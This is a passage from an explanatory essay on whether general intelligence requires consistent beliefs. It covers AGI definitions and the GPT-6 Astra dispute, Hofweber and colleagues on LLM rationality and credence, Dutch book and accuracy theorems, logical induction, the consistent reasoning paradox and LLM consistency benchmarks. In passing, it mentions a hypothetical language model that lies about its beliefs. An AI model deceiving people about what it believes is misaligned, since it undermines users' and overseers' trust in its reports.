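| Associative memory, which includes applying a user's corrections consistently over time | 4% | 0% | 0% |

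A typical deduction question gives facts about who knows whom and asks who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree. Answering it requires drawing the right conclusion from the given premises. A model can do this well and still contradict itself from one chat to the next. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, but its successor GPT-5.4 was often inconsistent on stacked negations in the reformulation study.

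Avoiding invented facts has a closer logical connection to consistency, because a model that contradicts itself about history has asserted at least one falsehood. But a test covers only a sample of questions, so a model could pass it and still contradict itself on questions that aren't on the test.

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions, in case a company has trained its model on the test. Their scheme uses rewording to guard against cheating and gives no points for consistent answers. They could add consistency as an eleventh ability, but they would presumably measure it against a well-educated adult, and such adults contradict themselves fairly often.

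*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same psychological theory, but uses "coherence" to mean being adequate at everything from reasoning to memory, with no severe weakness. By that measure, a machine with evenly good scores would be highly coherent even if it often contradicted itself.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had been reached. A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

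OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). A machine that contradicts itself can meet this definition if it still outperforms humans at most of this work. Before Astra, Brockman had told an interviewer that he expected AGI to be "jagged", meaning excellent at most tasks and strangely poor at a few, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Inconsistency could be one of those weaknesses. A jagged machine fails the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which requires parity with humans across the whole range of abilities, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) emphasises.

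The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued against the claim. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but wrote that the key question was how robustly it could build symbolic models of the world, and that he expected problems with open-ended tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that after Huang's announcement, Marcus added that Astra met perhaps one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

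Neither side's published arguments depended on whether Astra's beliefs are consistent. Marcus came closest, since a robust model of the world should produce compatible answers to related questions, but his post does not mention consistency.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 99.9% when the testing software kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test, which, according to Business Standard, removes that reasoning after every move. Similarly, Filbry and colleagues found far fewer consistency violations when a model could see its earlier answers. Anyone testing a machine for consistency or general intelligence therefore has to decide whether "the machine" means the model alone or the model together with a record of its earlier reasoning and answers.

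### Whether a language model can be irrational

Definitions of intelligence based on performance don't address whether a contradiction is a flaw when it doesn't reduce a machine's performance. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a contradiction is a flaw in some language models but not in others.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two senses of "rational". In the thin sense, a machine is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, so a good chess program qualifies however it chooses its moves. In the richer sense, its behaviour has to come from internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and we can criticise those states as well as the behaviour. Hofweber and colleagues are interested in the richer sense. Dennett tied having beliefs to predictable behaviour, so someone who agrees with him will doubt that the two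 senses can differ much. Hofweber and colleagues also assume that a model's internal states represent the world, which other researchers dispute.

Hofweber and colleagues then distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational because she breaks a rule that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such rule applies to it. So before calling a model irrational, we have to show that the rules apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as separate from the question of how well the model follows them. If Cherniak is right that believers need minimal consistency, the two questions overlap, because following the rules badly enough would show that they did not apply to the model.

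The rules apply to a model only if it has beliefs. On this account, a state is a belief if truth is its *standard of correctness*, so that being false is enough to make it defective. Storing information is not sufficient for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. Representing the world is not sufficient either. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but believing it is a mistake, even if the extra confidence helps you in the kitchen.

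A language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, seems to fail this requirement. Its internal states are supposed to improve its predictions. They may include a picture of the world, but a simpler, false picture would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better than a true one.

This step also threatens human beliefs. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and true beliefs helped with that, much as a true picture of the world helps to predict text. If serving another purpose disqualifies the model's states, it is hard to see why it doesn't disqualify ours. It would also disqualify the "beliefs" of NARS, whose ultimate purpose is to connect goals with actions rather than to describe the world accurately.

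After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune models like ChatGPT, often by having people rate their answers and adjusting the model to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. They think the same could happen to a model that receives images from a camera, or to one trained on text that its developers chose because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

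Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what they take to be true, and compare this with the old worry that our senses show us only how things appear. But raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. If a model's states exist partly to please people, a false state that pleases them may be serving its purpose.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model ought to be consistent if it has beliefs that aim at truth, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. A purely pre-trained model has no such obligation, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions and reproducing them is part of its task. The preface paradox is a problem for the argument that aiming at truth requires consistency, because the author in the paradox would lose many true beliefs by making her beliefs consistent. Aiming at truth still favours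 giving up plain contradictions between two beliefs, which most tests look for.

Hofweber and colleagues also offer a definition of credence for language models. After the question "Is it the case that *p*?", they add up the probabilities of every reply that agrees, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for every reply that disagrees. Then:

credence in *p* = agreement ÷ (agreement + disagreement)

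Say a model gives a total probability of 0.45 to agreeing that it will rain in Oslo, 0.30 to disagreeing, and 0.25 to evasive replies such as "I can't predict the weather". Its credence in rain is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. Without the division, evasive replies would make every belief look weaker than it is. The definition allows incoherence, because the credence in no rain comes from a separate question and could also be 0.6. Replies such as "I am quite sure" don't count towards either total, so that researchers can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences.

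This gives a number for every claim, but the number may not measure how strongly the model believes the claim. Kim and Kang found that a related score depends heavily on the text before the answer, and dividing by agreement plus disagreement does not remove that kind of effect. Hofweber and colleagues also limit their definition to "revealed" belief, because the definition would otherwise give the wrong result for a model that lies.

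Their argument that credences should be coherent relies on a theorem that James Joyce published in 1998. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower (better) Brier score whatever the facts turn out to be. If a model's goal is truth, this is a reason for it to be coherent. However, the theorem guarantees only that some coherent credences are better. A model that changed its credences from 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to 0 for rain and 1 for no rain would become coherent, but its score would be much worse if it rained.

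Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the argument to revising beliefs over time. They think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, and that when engineers edit a model, the model is not responding to reasons. They may underrate what happens within a single chat, where a model receives new information and can respond to it. Filbry and colleagues tested this with games of Twenty Questions.

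Even if a model ought to be consistent, a contradiction in its answers is hard to interpret. The model may have failed to give the true answers it was fine-tuned to give, or it may have accurately reproduced disagreements in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on partly artificial text that contains a known amount of incoherence. They report that in their own experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms affect models. A sceptic could conclude the opposite, because a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

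### Condition, symptom or irrelevance

One view is that general intelligence requires consistency. Davidson's and Dennett's accounts of belief support this view if intelligence requires beliefs, and so does a recent proposal to define understanding by resistance to Dutch books. The required level of consistency must be low enough for humans to meet. Hofweber and colleagues make a weaker claim: a machine can behave intelligently without having beliefs, and if it does have beliefs, contradictions among them are a fault, but the machine may still be intelligent.

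Consistency might instead be a by-product of general intelligence. The skills that make a machine widely competent, such as deduction and accurate recall, would also tend to make its answers consistent with one another. Consistency should therefore rise as models improve, though it would never have to be perfect.

Under Legg and Hutter's formula and OpenAI's Charter, consistency matters only when a contradiction harms performance on a task. Consistency could still correlate with competence, so a correlation alone would not show that consistency matters. A better test would compare models that are equally competent on familiar tasks and see whether the more consistent ones do better on new tasks. Minsky would probably have objected to this test too, because it counts contradictions, and he thought a thinker's response to a contradiction mattered more.

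## What can be proved about inconsistent beliefs and about detecting them

Mathematicians have proved that a person with incoherent probabilities can be led to accept bets that lose money whatever happens, and that some other set of forecasts would be more accurate however things turn out. They have also proved that no thinker can find every inconsistency in its beliefs, so nobody can avoid these problems entirely.

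### The Dutch book theorem

A probability can be treated as the fair price of a bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 krone if it rains in Oslo tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 should consider 0.6 kroner a fair price for buying or selling the ticket.

The Oslo model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. These probabilities imply that 0.6 kroner is a fair price for a ticket on either outcome that pays 1 krone if it wins. A bettor sells the model half a ticket on each outcome for 0.3 kroner apiece, collecting 0.6 kroner in total. Exactly one of the half-tickets will win, so the bettor pays out 0.5 kroner and keeps 0.1 whatever the weather.

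Bets like these make up a Dutch book. The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in the 1920s that anyone who breaks the rules of probability is open to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he said so only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any finite collection of events, someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

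The Oslo case is small enough to prove in a few lines. Let the model give *p* to rain and *q* to no rain. The bettor buys *a* tickets on rain and *b* tickets on no rain, where a negative number means that he sells them. His profit is:

- *a*(1 − *p*) − *bq* if it rains
- *b*(1 − *q*) − *ap* if it stays dry

If *p* + *q* is more than 1, he sells half a ticket of each kind, so *a* and *b* are both −½. Both lines then equal (*p* + *q* − 1)/2, which is 0.1 in the Oslo case. If *p* + *q* is less than 1, he buys half a ticket of each kind and makes (1 − *p* − *q*)/2. If *p* + *q* equals 1, the lines become (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) and −*p*(*a* − *b*). These cannot both be positive, so no choice of bets guarantees him a profit.

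### How large the sure loss is

A model that gives 0.6 and 0.41 is open to a Dutch book just as surely as one that gives 0.9 and 0.9, although its fault is much smaller. The sure-loss measure that Andrews and Sarkar use tells such cases apart:

sure loss = the maximum, over all permitted bets, of the minimum, over all outcomes *j*, of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ × (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the bets that maximize his profit in the worst outcome. He may trade at most one ticket in total, since otherwise he could multiply any sure profit by betting more.

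The measure also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. The coherent pair nearest to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5, so each probability changes by 0.1.

The bettor cannot guarantee himself a profit of more than 0.1. If both prices were 0.5, he could not guarantee any profit. The model's prices each differ from 0.5 by 0.1, and he trades at most one ticket, so the difference can add at most 0.1 to his profit.

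To see why he can always make this much, suppose an opponent chooses how probable each outcome is. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor puts his whole stake on the ticket whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability, and that gap is his expected profit. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent probabilities nearest to the prices, which make the largest gap as small as possible. Andrews and Sarkar apply the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, which guarantees the bettor the same expected profit even if he has to bet first. His bets must then earn that much on average for every choice of probabilities, including certainty about any one outcome, so they make that profit whatever happens.

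The formula also covers events that are not opposites. For example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. A bettor could buy half a ticket on the first claim for 0.3 and sell half a ticket on the second for 0.4. Whenever he has to pay out on the second claim, he collects the same amount on the first, so he gains at least 0.1. The forecaster's sure loss is the same as in the Oslo case.

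The size of the loss depends on how we limit the bets. Say a model gives each of ten election candidates a 0.12 chance of winning. Its probabilities add up to 1.2, as in Oslo, but the bettor has to spread his one ticket over ten candidates. He sells a tenth of a ticket on each, collects 0.12 in total, pays out 0.1, and makes only 0.02. If he could trade a whole ticket on every event, he would make 0.2 both here and in the Oslo case. With that limit, the measure equals the *sum* of the changes needed to reach coherence, and it grows with every separate fault. With one ticket in total, a model that makes the Oslo mistake about a hundred unrelated cities scores no worse than a model that makes it once.

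The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed measuring the degree of incoherence as a guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets, and compared several ways of measuring that size. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, point out that AI researchers had independently developed measures of inconsistency for databases. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compared betting measures with distance measures and concluded that one betting measure and its matching distance measure best capture how incoherent a person is overall.

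### The accuracy theorem

Incoherent forecasts are less accurate than they could be, even if nobody bets on them. James Joyce proved a theorem about this in 1998, and we can illustrate it with the Oslo case by adding up the squared errors of the two forecasts. If it rains, 0.6 for rain is off by 0.4 and 0.6 for no rain is off by 0.6, which gives 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is again 0.52. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so it was possible to work out before seeing the weather that they would have the smaller total.

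The same thing happens with Gemini's Donbass forecasts if we replace 0.6 and 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.7:

| Share of Donbass under Russian control | Squared error of 0.6 and 0.8 | Squared error of 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| At least 70% but below 75% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 75% or more | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The proof is geometric. Picture a square with the probability of rain along one side and the probability of no rain along the other. The true outcome is the corner (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between these corners, and a forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the true corner. The model's forecast, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the model's forecast to either corner equals the squared distance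 from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner plus the squared distance between the two forecasts, or 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02. With more events the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube, but the same argument works.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the theorem for every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Under squared error, which is proper, someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. They also proved the converse, that no other forecast is sure to do at least as well as a coherent one. Without the converse, coherent forecasters might be as badly off as incoherent ones.

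The theorem fails for some other ways of measuring error. If we add up the plain errors instead of their squares, 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. No coherent pair is sure to do better. But plain error is not a proper rule, since a forecaster who believes 0.6 can expect a lower error by exaggerating, and that is a good reason not to use it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to many proper rules that don't simply add up a score for each event.

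Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) prove in *Dominating countably many forecasts* that the betting and accuracy standards agree about which forecasts are faulty when the scoring rules are additive. Incoherence can also be graded by how much accuracy a forecaster could have gained for certain, which is 0.02 in the Oslo case. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses Predd and colleagues' theorem to build measures of this type.

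Becoming less incoherent can make a forecaster more accurate even if some incoherence remains. If the Oslo model moved only halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, its squared error would fall from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever the weather turned out to be. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, prove that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. This matters because no real thinker is likely to become perfectly coherent.

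With yes-or-no beliefs, by contrast, accuracy does not rule out every inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a scheme in which each true belief earns points and each false one loses them. Suppose a truth earns 1 point and a falsehood loses 9. Someone who believes two claims that cannot both be true scores at most 1 − 9 = −8, so she would do better to believe neither and score 0. But someone who believes that each ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery with one winner will lose is right 999 times and wrong once. She scores 990, so she does better to keep her inconsistent beliefs than to give them all up and score 0. With these scores, accuracy rules out inconsistent sets of up to nine beliefs and allows some larger ones. A bigger penalty for falsehoods would rule out larger sets too, but no finite penalty would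 rule out all inconsistent sets.

### What an incoherent forecaster should do

A common objection to the betting theorem is that nobody has to bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, replies that the bets only expose a fault that was already there. If someone believes a claim but disbelieves "this claim or that one", her beliefs are defective whether or not she acts on them. Christensen thinks much the same of someone who is *more confident* of the claim than of "this claim or that one". Likewise, the Oslo model's valuation of 1.2 kroner for a pair of tickets that always pays exactly 1 krone is wrong even if nobody trades.

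De Finetti's theorem also assumes that a credence is a price at which someone would both buy and sell, an assumption that the philosopher Alan Hájek starts with and later relaxes. Suppose one ticket pays 1 krone if it rains and another pays 1 krone if it doesn't. A cautious person might pay at most 0.4 kroner for either ticket and sell either for no less than 0.6. A bettor who sold her both tickets would collect at most 0.8 kroner and owe her 1, and one who bought both from her would pay at least 1.2 and receive 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But she is not a counterexample to the theorem, because she doesn't have a single credence in rain. The accuracy theorem doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't involve prices, though it does assume that a proper scoring rule is the right measure of accuracy.

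Neither theorem identifies which coherent probabilities an incoherent forecaster should adopt. De Finetti's theorem treats all coherent probabilities alike, because none is open to a Dutch book. The accuracy theorem narrows the choice, since only coherent pairs that give rain a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51 are certain to be more accurate than 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain.

But suppose the model's evidence does support 0.6 for rain, and its mistake was the 0.6 for no rain. It should then move to 0.6 and 0.4, which scores 0.32 if it rains but 0.72 if it stays dry, so it is not a sure improvement. Defenders of the theorem can accept this and say that it shows 0.6 and 0.6 is a bad forecast, and that the forecaster should look at her evidence to find a better one. This reply is sensible, but it means that moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones may take them further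 from its evidence.

### Why checking for inconsistency is hard

Describing one situation in which all the beliefs on a long list are true shows that they are consistent, and anyone can check such a description quickly. Finding such a situation may be hard, and showing that none exists may mean ruling out an enormous number of situations. Cherniak's 20-billion-year figure is for checking with truth tables, but better methods also seem to be slow on the hardest cases.

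In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for deciding whether any list of claims built with "and", "or" and "not" is consistent would give a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Consistency is harder to check when beliefs also use "every" and "some". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in all cases whether such beliefs are consistent. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. But if it has found none after a year, there is in general no way to tell whether it ever will.

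Probabilities raise the same difficulty. Predd and colleagues note that *n* events can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways, like the rows of a truth table. A computer can quickly calculate a sure loss from a list of the possible outcomes, but as *n* grows, the list soon becomes too long to write down.

Andrews and Sarkar sorted each day's stock return into one of four ranges and asked about at most four days, which gives only 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes. With so few outcomes, they could find every Dutch book among the answers they collected. But asking about more events can only raise the sure loss or leave it unchanged, so a model that scores zero on one set of questions may still be incoherent on others.

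### Logical omniscience and logical induction

Full coherence also requires *logical omniscience*, knowing everything that follows from what one believes, including every truth of logic and mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any other claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent thinker is never more confident of a claim than of something that follows from it. So if the digit is a 7, she must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated the digit.

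A mathematician who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a credence of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, since there are ten possible digits. But anyone with a computer could calculate the digit and be certain to win money from her, using a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is a 7. If it is, he buys the ticket from her for 0.1 and collects 1. If it isn't, he sells her the ticket for 0.1 and pays out nothing. She is incoherent in the strict sense, but only because she hasn't done a long calculation.

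Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replaced coherence with a standard that a limited thinker can meet. They imagine a stock market in mathematical claims, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Each day the thinker announces a price for every claim, equal to its current credence in that claim, while a slow, reliable process proves one theorem after another. Traders may buy and sell at these prices, but each must choose its trades by an *efficient* method, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

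A thinker is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. A trader may profit from the thinker's mistakes for a while, but not forever. The mathematician passes this test for remote digits of π, as long as no efficient method predicts them better than chance. Her price of 0.1 is then about right on average, so a trader who repeatedly buys "the digit is a 7" will not make unlimited profits.

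Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard. Roughly, their program simulates more and more traders, pools their trades, limits how much each can lose, and sets the day's prices so that the pool makes almost no profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the result briefly, saying that for any process that supplies the theorems, such a program exists.

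A logical inductor's probabilities become coherent in the limit. More usefully, they can reflect relationships between claims before the inductor has determined which claims are true. Suppose one claim is that a certain program will output 0, and another is that it will output 1. At most one can be true, so a good reasoner should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even before it can run the program. Logical inductors learn to do this for patterns that an efficient method can recognise.

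The standard is hard to use as a test because it concerns only what happens in the long run. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, so no finite set of answers from a language model could show that the model fails the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses its resources inefficiently and call it "ultimately impractical". They did prove that a thinker can be incoherent every day and still reason well by a precise standard.

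### The consistent reasoning paradox

Turing said that an infallible machine could not be intelligent. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue something similar in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, and give consistency as the reason.

By their definition, an AI reasons consistently if it always gives an answer and, whenever it answers one version of a question correctly, it also answers every equivalent version correctly. For example, if it can say who is taller when told that John is 178 cm and Lisa is 179 cm, it must also answer correctly when the sentences come in a different order. The definition concerns whether correct answers stay correct when a question is reworded, which is different from whether the AI's beliefs could all be true together. An AI that answered every version of every question wrongly would therefore count as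 consistent.

In one of their examples, Jen needs a total chemotherapy dose of 1 from two treatments, each with its own delivery rate, and wants to finish as soon as possible. She should use only the faster one. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should have the second treatment for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any mixture is equally good.

The problem becomes hard when the question gives each rate as a computer program that prints it to any requested accuracy. Many programs can describe the same number, just as 1.000… and 0.999… do. If the rates differ, the AI can run both programs until the difference shows. If they are equal, the AI will never see a difference, but it can never be sure that one won't appear later.

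Someone who knows the AI's code can exploit this. In simplified form, he writes a program for the first rate that contains a copy of the AI and runs it on the question in which the program appears. Until the copy answers, the program prints 1/2, the same as the second rate. If the copy recommends the first treatment, the program makes the first rate very slightly lower than 1/2, and if it recommends the second, very slightly higher. Either way, the AI's answer is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any AI that always answers will fail on infinitely many questions of this kind. If the programs are in MATLAB, they can write a question that a given AI fails on and that is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program.

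The result is paradoxical because an AI can answer the same problems correctly if each one comes in only one version. Only one problem in the collection has equal rates, so the AI's designers can build in the answer to its single version. For every other problem, the AI can wait until the rates differ. When the AI has to accept all versions, infinitely many of them describe equal rates, and no program can recognise them all.

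A second AI could not reliably catch the first AI's mistakes, even if it were given a correct answer to each question. If it is given "only the first treatment" and the first AI said "only the second", the first AI is wrong if the rates differ but right if they are equal. No checker, even one that uses randomness, can guarantee a better than even chance of being right on *every* question.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI that never gives a wrong answer must be able to say "I don't know", and they prove that one such AI exists for these problems. It takes a time limit along with the question. If it finds the answer in time, it gives the answer and a proof. Otherwise it says "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it answers every question except those in which the rates are equal. It needs the limit because no program can recognise all the questions it should give up on.

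### Whether the paradox applies to general intelligence

Bastounis and colleagues claim that their result holds for any artificial general intelligence. They reason that such a machine must pass the Turing test, that passing it requires imitating a human, and that humans reason consistently about basic arithmetic. But humans do so only with ordinary questions like the one about Lisa and John. Nobody could reliably answer a question about two rates if one rate were given as a long program designed to mislead, so a machine that failed on it would still be imitating humans well. The performance definitions of general intelligence that researchers now use also don't require a machine to pass the Turing test or to answer every version of every question.

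Another difficulty is that a question containing an AI's program could be far too long for a human to read. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a human can answer some questions of any length. For example, she can name the last digit of a very long string by scrolling to the end. But she can answer that question without reading most of it. They also point out that their trick needs only the part of the AI's code that handles basic arithmetic, which could be short. In a language model, however, nobody knows how to separate that part from the rest.

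The proof that such a machine cannot be "almost sure" of its answers rules out only a guarantee that covers every question, including questions built to defeat the machine. A machine could still give the right answer to nearly every question that people actually ask, and correctly report that the answer is probably right. Bastounis and colleagues show that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, both from 2024, solved one version of the chemotherapy problem and failed another. These failures resemble the paradox, but the models may have been bad at the calculation.

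A machine that always answers must sometimes be wrong, even about problems it could solve in another form, so a reliable machine must be able to give up. This gives some support to Turing's remark about infallible machines, but it doesn't show that an intelligent machine must contradict itself.

### How much incoherence an agent can bear

The theorems about losses from inconsistent beliefs assume either a bettor who knows all of an agent's probabilities and can trade on any of them, or a fixed rule for scoring them, but most people who ask a language model about the weather only want to know whether to take an umbrella. Konek (2022) argues in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that being open to a Dutch book is a sure sign that someone's credences guide her actions worse than they need to, but that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how much worse.

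The Oslo model, for example, gives a probability of 0.6 when asked about rain and also 0.6 when asked about a dry day, which implies 0.4 for rain. This incoherence doesn't affect someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3, because she will take it in either case. But if she takes it only when the chance is above 0.5, her decision will depend on which question she asks.

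No theorem establishes how often a real decision would change if the chance of rain were 0.6 instead of 0.4. That depends on what people use the model for and how far apart its answers to related questions are.

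## Tests of yes-or-no answers in language models

A tester can catch a language model in a contradiction without knowing the right answers, as long as she knows how the answers must be logically related. For example, if a model says yes to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is it false that an albatross is an organism?", she can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing what an albatross is.

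### How to build a test

The tester starts with a claim, often from a database of facts, and writes other claims logically related to it. She puts each claim to the model as a question in a new chat, so the model can't copy its earlier answers. Then she counts the combinations of answers that cannot all be right.

| Relation | Questions | Answers that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Is an albatross a bird?" "Do albatrosses belong to the birds?" | yes and no, in either order |
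| Negation | "Is an albatross an organism?" "Is it false that an albatross is an organism?" | the same answer twice |
| Entailment | "Is an albatross a bird?" "Is an albatross an animal?" | yes, then no |
| Symmetry | "Does Norway border Sweden?" "Does Sweden border Norway?" | yes and no, in either order |
| Transitivity | "Is Oslo north of Berlin?" "Is Berlin north of Rome?" "Is Oslo north of Rome?" | yes, yes, then no |
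| Reversal | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then anyone but Tom Cruise |

The tester has to get the logic right too. The entailment pair assumes that all birds are animals. A model that denied this would be badly wrong about birds, but it could call the albatross a bird and not an animal without contradicting itself, so a careful tester also asks whether all birds are animals. A transitivity test that used "near" instead of "north of" would run into Minsky's problem and penalise models for sensible answers.

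Violation rates for different relations are hard to compare. A model that answered yes or no at random, with equal probability, would contradict itself on half of the rewording pairs, but on only a quarter of the entailment pairs and an eighth of the transitivity triples, because a smaller share of the possible answer combinations is contradictory. A model that answered yes to everything would fail every negation test but pass all the other yes-or-no tests in the table.

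### Four tests from 2021 to 2024

Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). It is a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that express 38 relations in 328 wordings. One relation is between a television series and the network that first showed it, so a consistent model should complete "The series originally aired on ..." and "The series premiered on ..." with the same network. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar models, which are tiny by current standards, and found that all were poor at this, though much better on some relations than on others.

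Newer models rarely fail when a question is reworded this simply. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, by Gu and Chen, included questions rewritten in the passive voice. Five models they tested in April 2026 answered both versions correctly in 94% to 99.7% of cases. But these were easy questions with definite answers. When a model is unsure, rewording can still change its answer, as with Gemini's two different probabilities for a death toll in the thousands.

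In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can use a fact in both directions. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained older models on sentences about invented people. A model that had learned "A is B" was no more likely to produce A when asked about B than a random name. But models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt.

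A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is only incomplete, in Parikh's sense, but it contradicts itself if it then names somebody else. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) still cites the reversal curse as an example of models failing at basic logic, but does not retest it. Figures for GPT-4 are weak evidence about models released three years later.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues tested whether language models judge their own answers to be correct. ChatGPT at the time answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4's answers and verdicts were consistent 76% of the time. Some reasoning models from 2025 do far better on a similar test by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, which is part of a larger study described below.

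Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested models on combinations of facts rather than single facts. They built three sets of claims from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, and combined the claims using "and", "or" and "not". A model that accepts "Oslo is in Norway" and "Norway borders Sweden" should also accept the two joined by "and". They found that models of the time lacked this consistency, especially when the combinations were complex.

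Gu and Chen's results suggest that newer models answer most questions about short combinations correctly. On questions about De Morgan's laws, such as the rule that "not both" means the same as "at least one is not", four of their five models got both versions right every time, and the fifth, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 96% of cases. However, the test had only 50 groups of these questions, and each question supplied the facts needed to answer it, whereas Ghosh and colleagues tested models on claims about the world.

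### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model can also fail to follow a rule it has just stated correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

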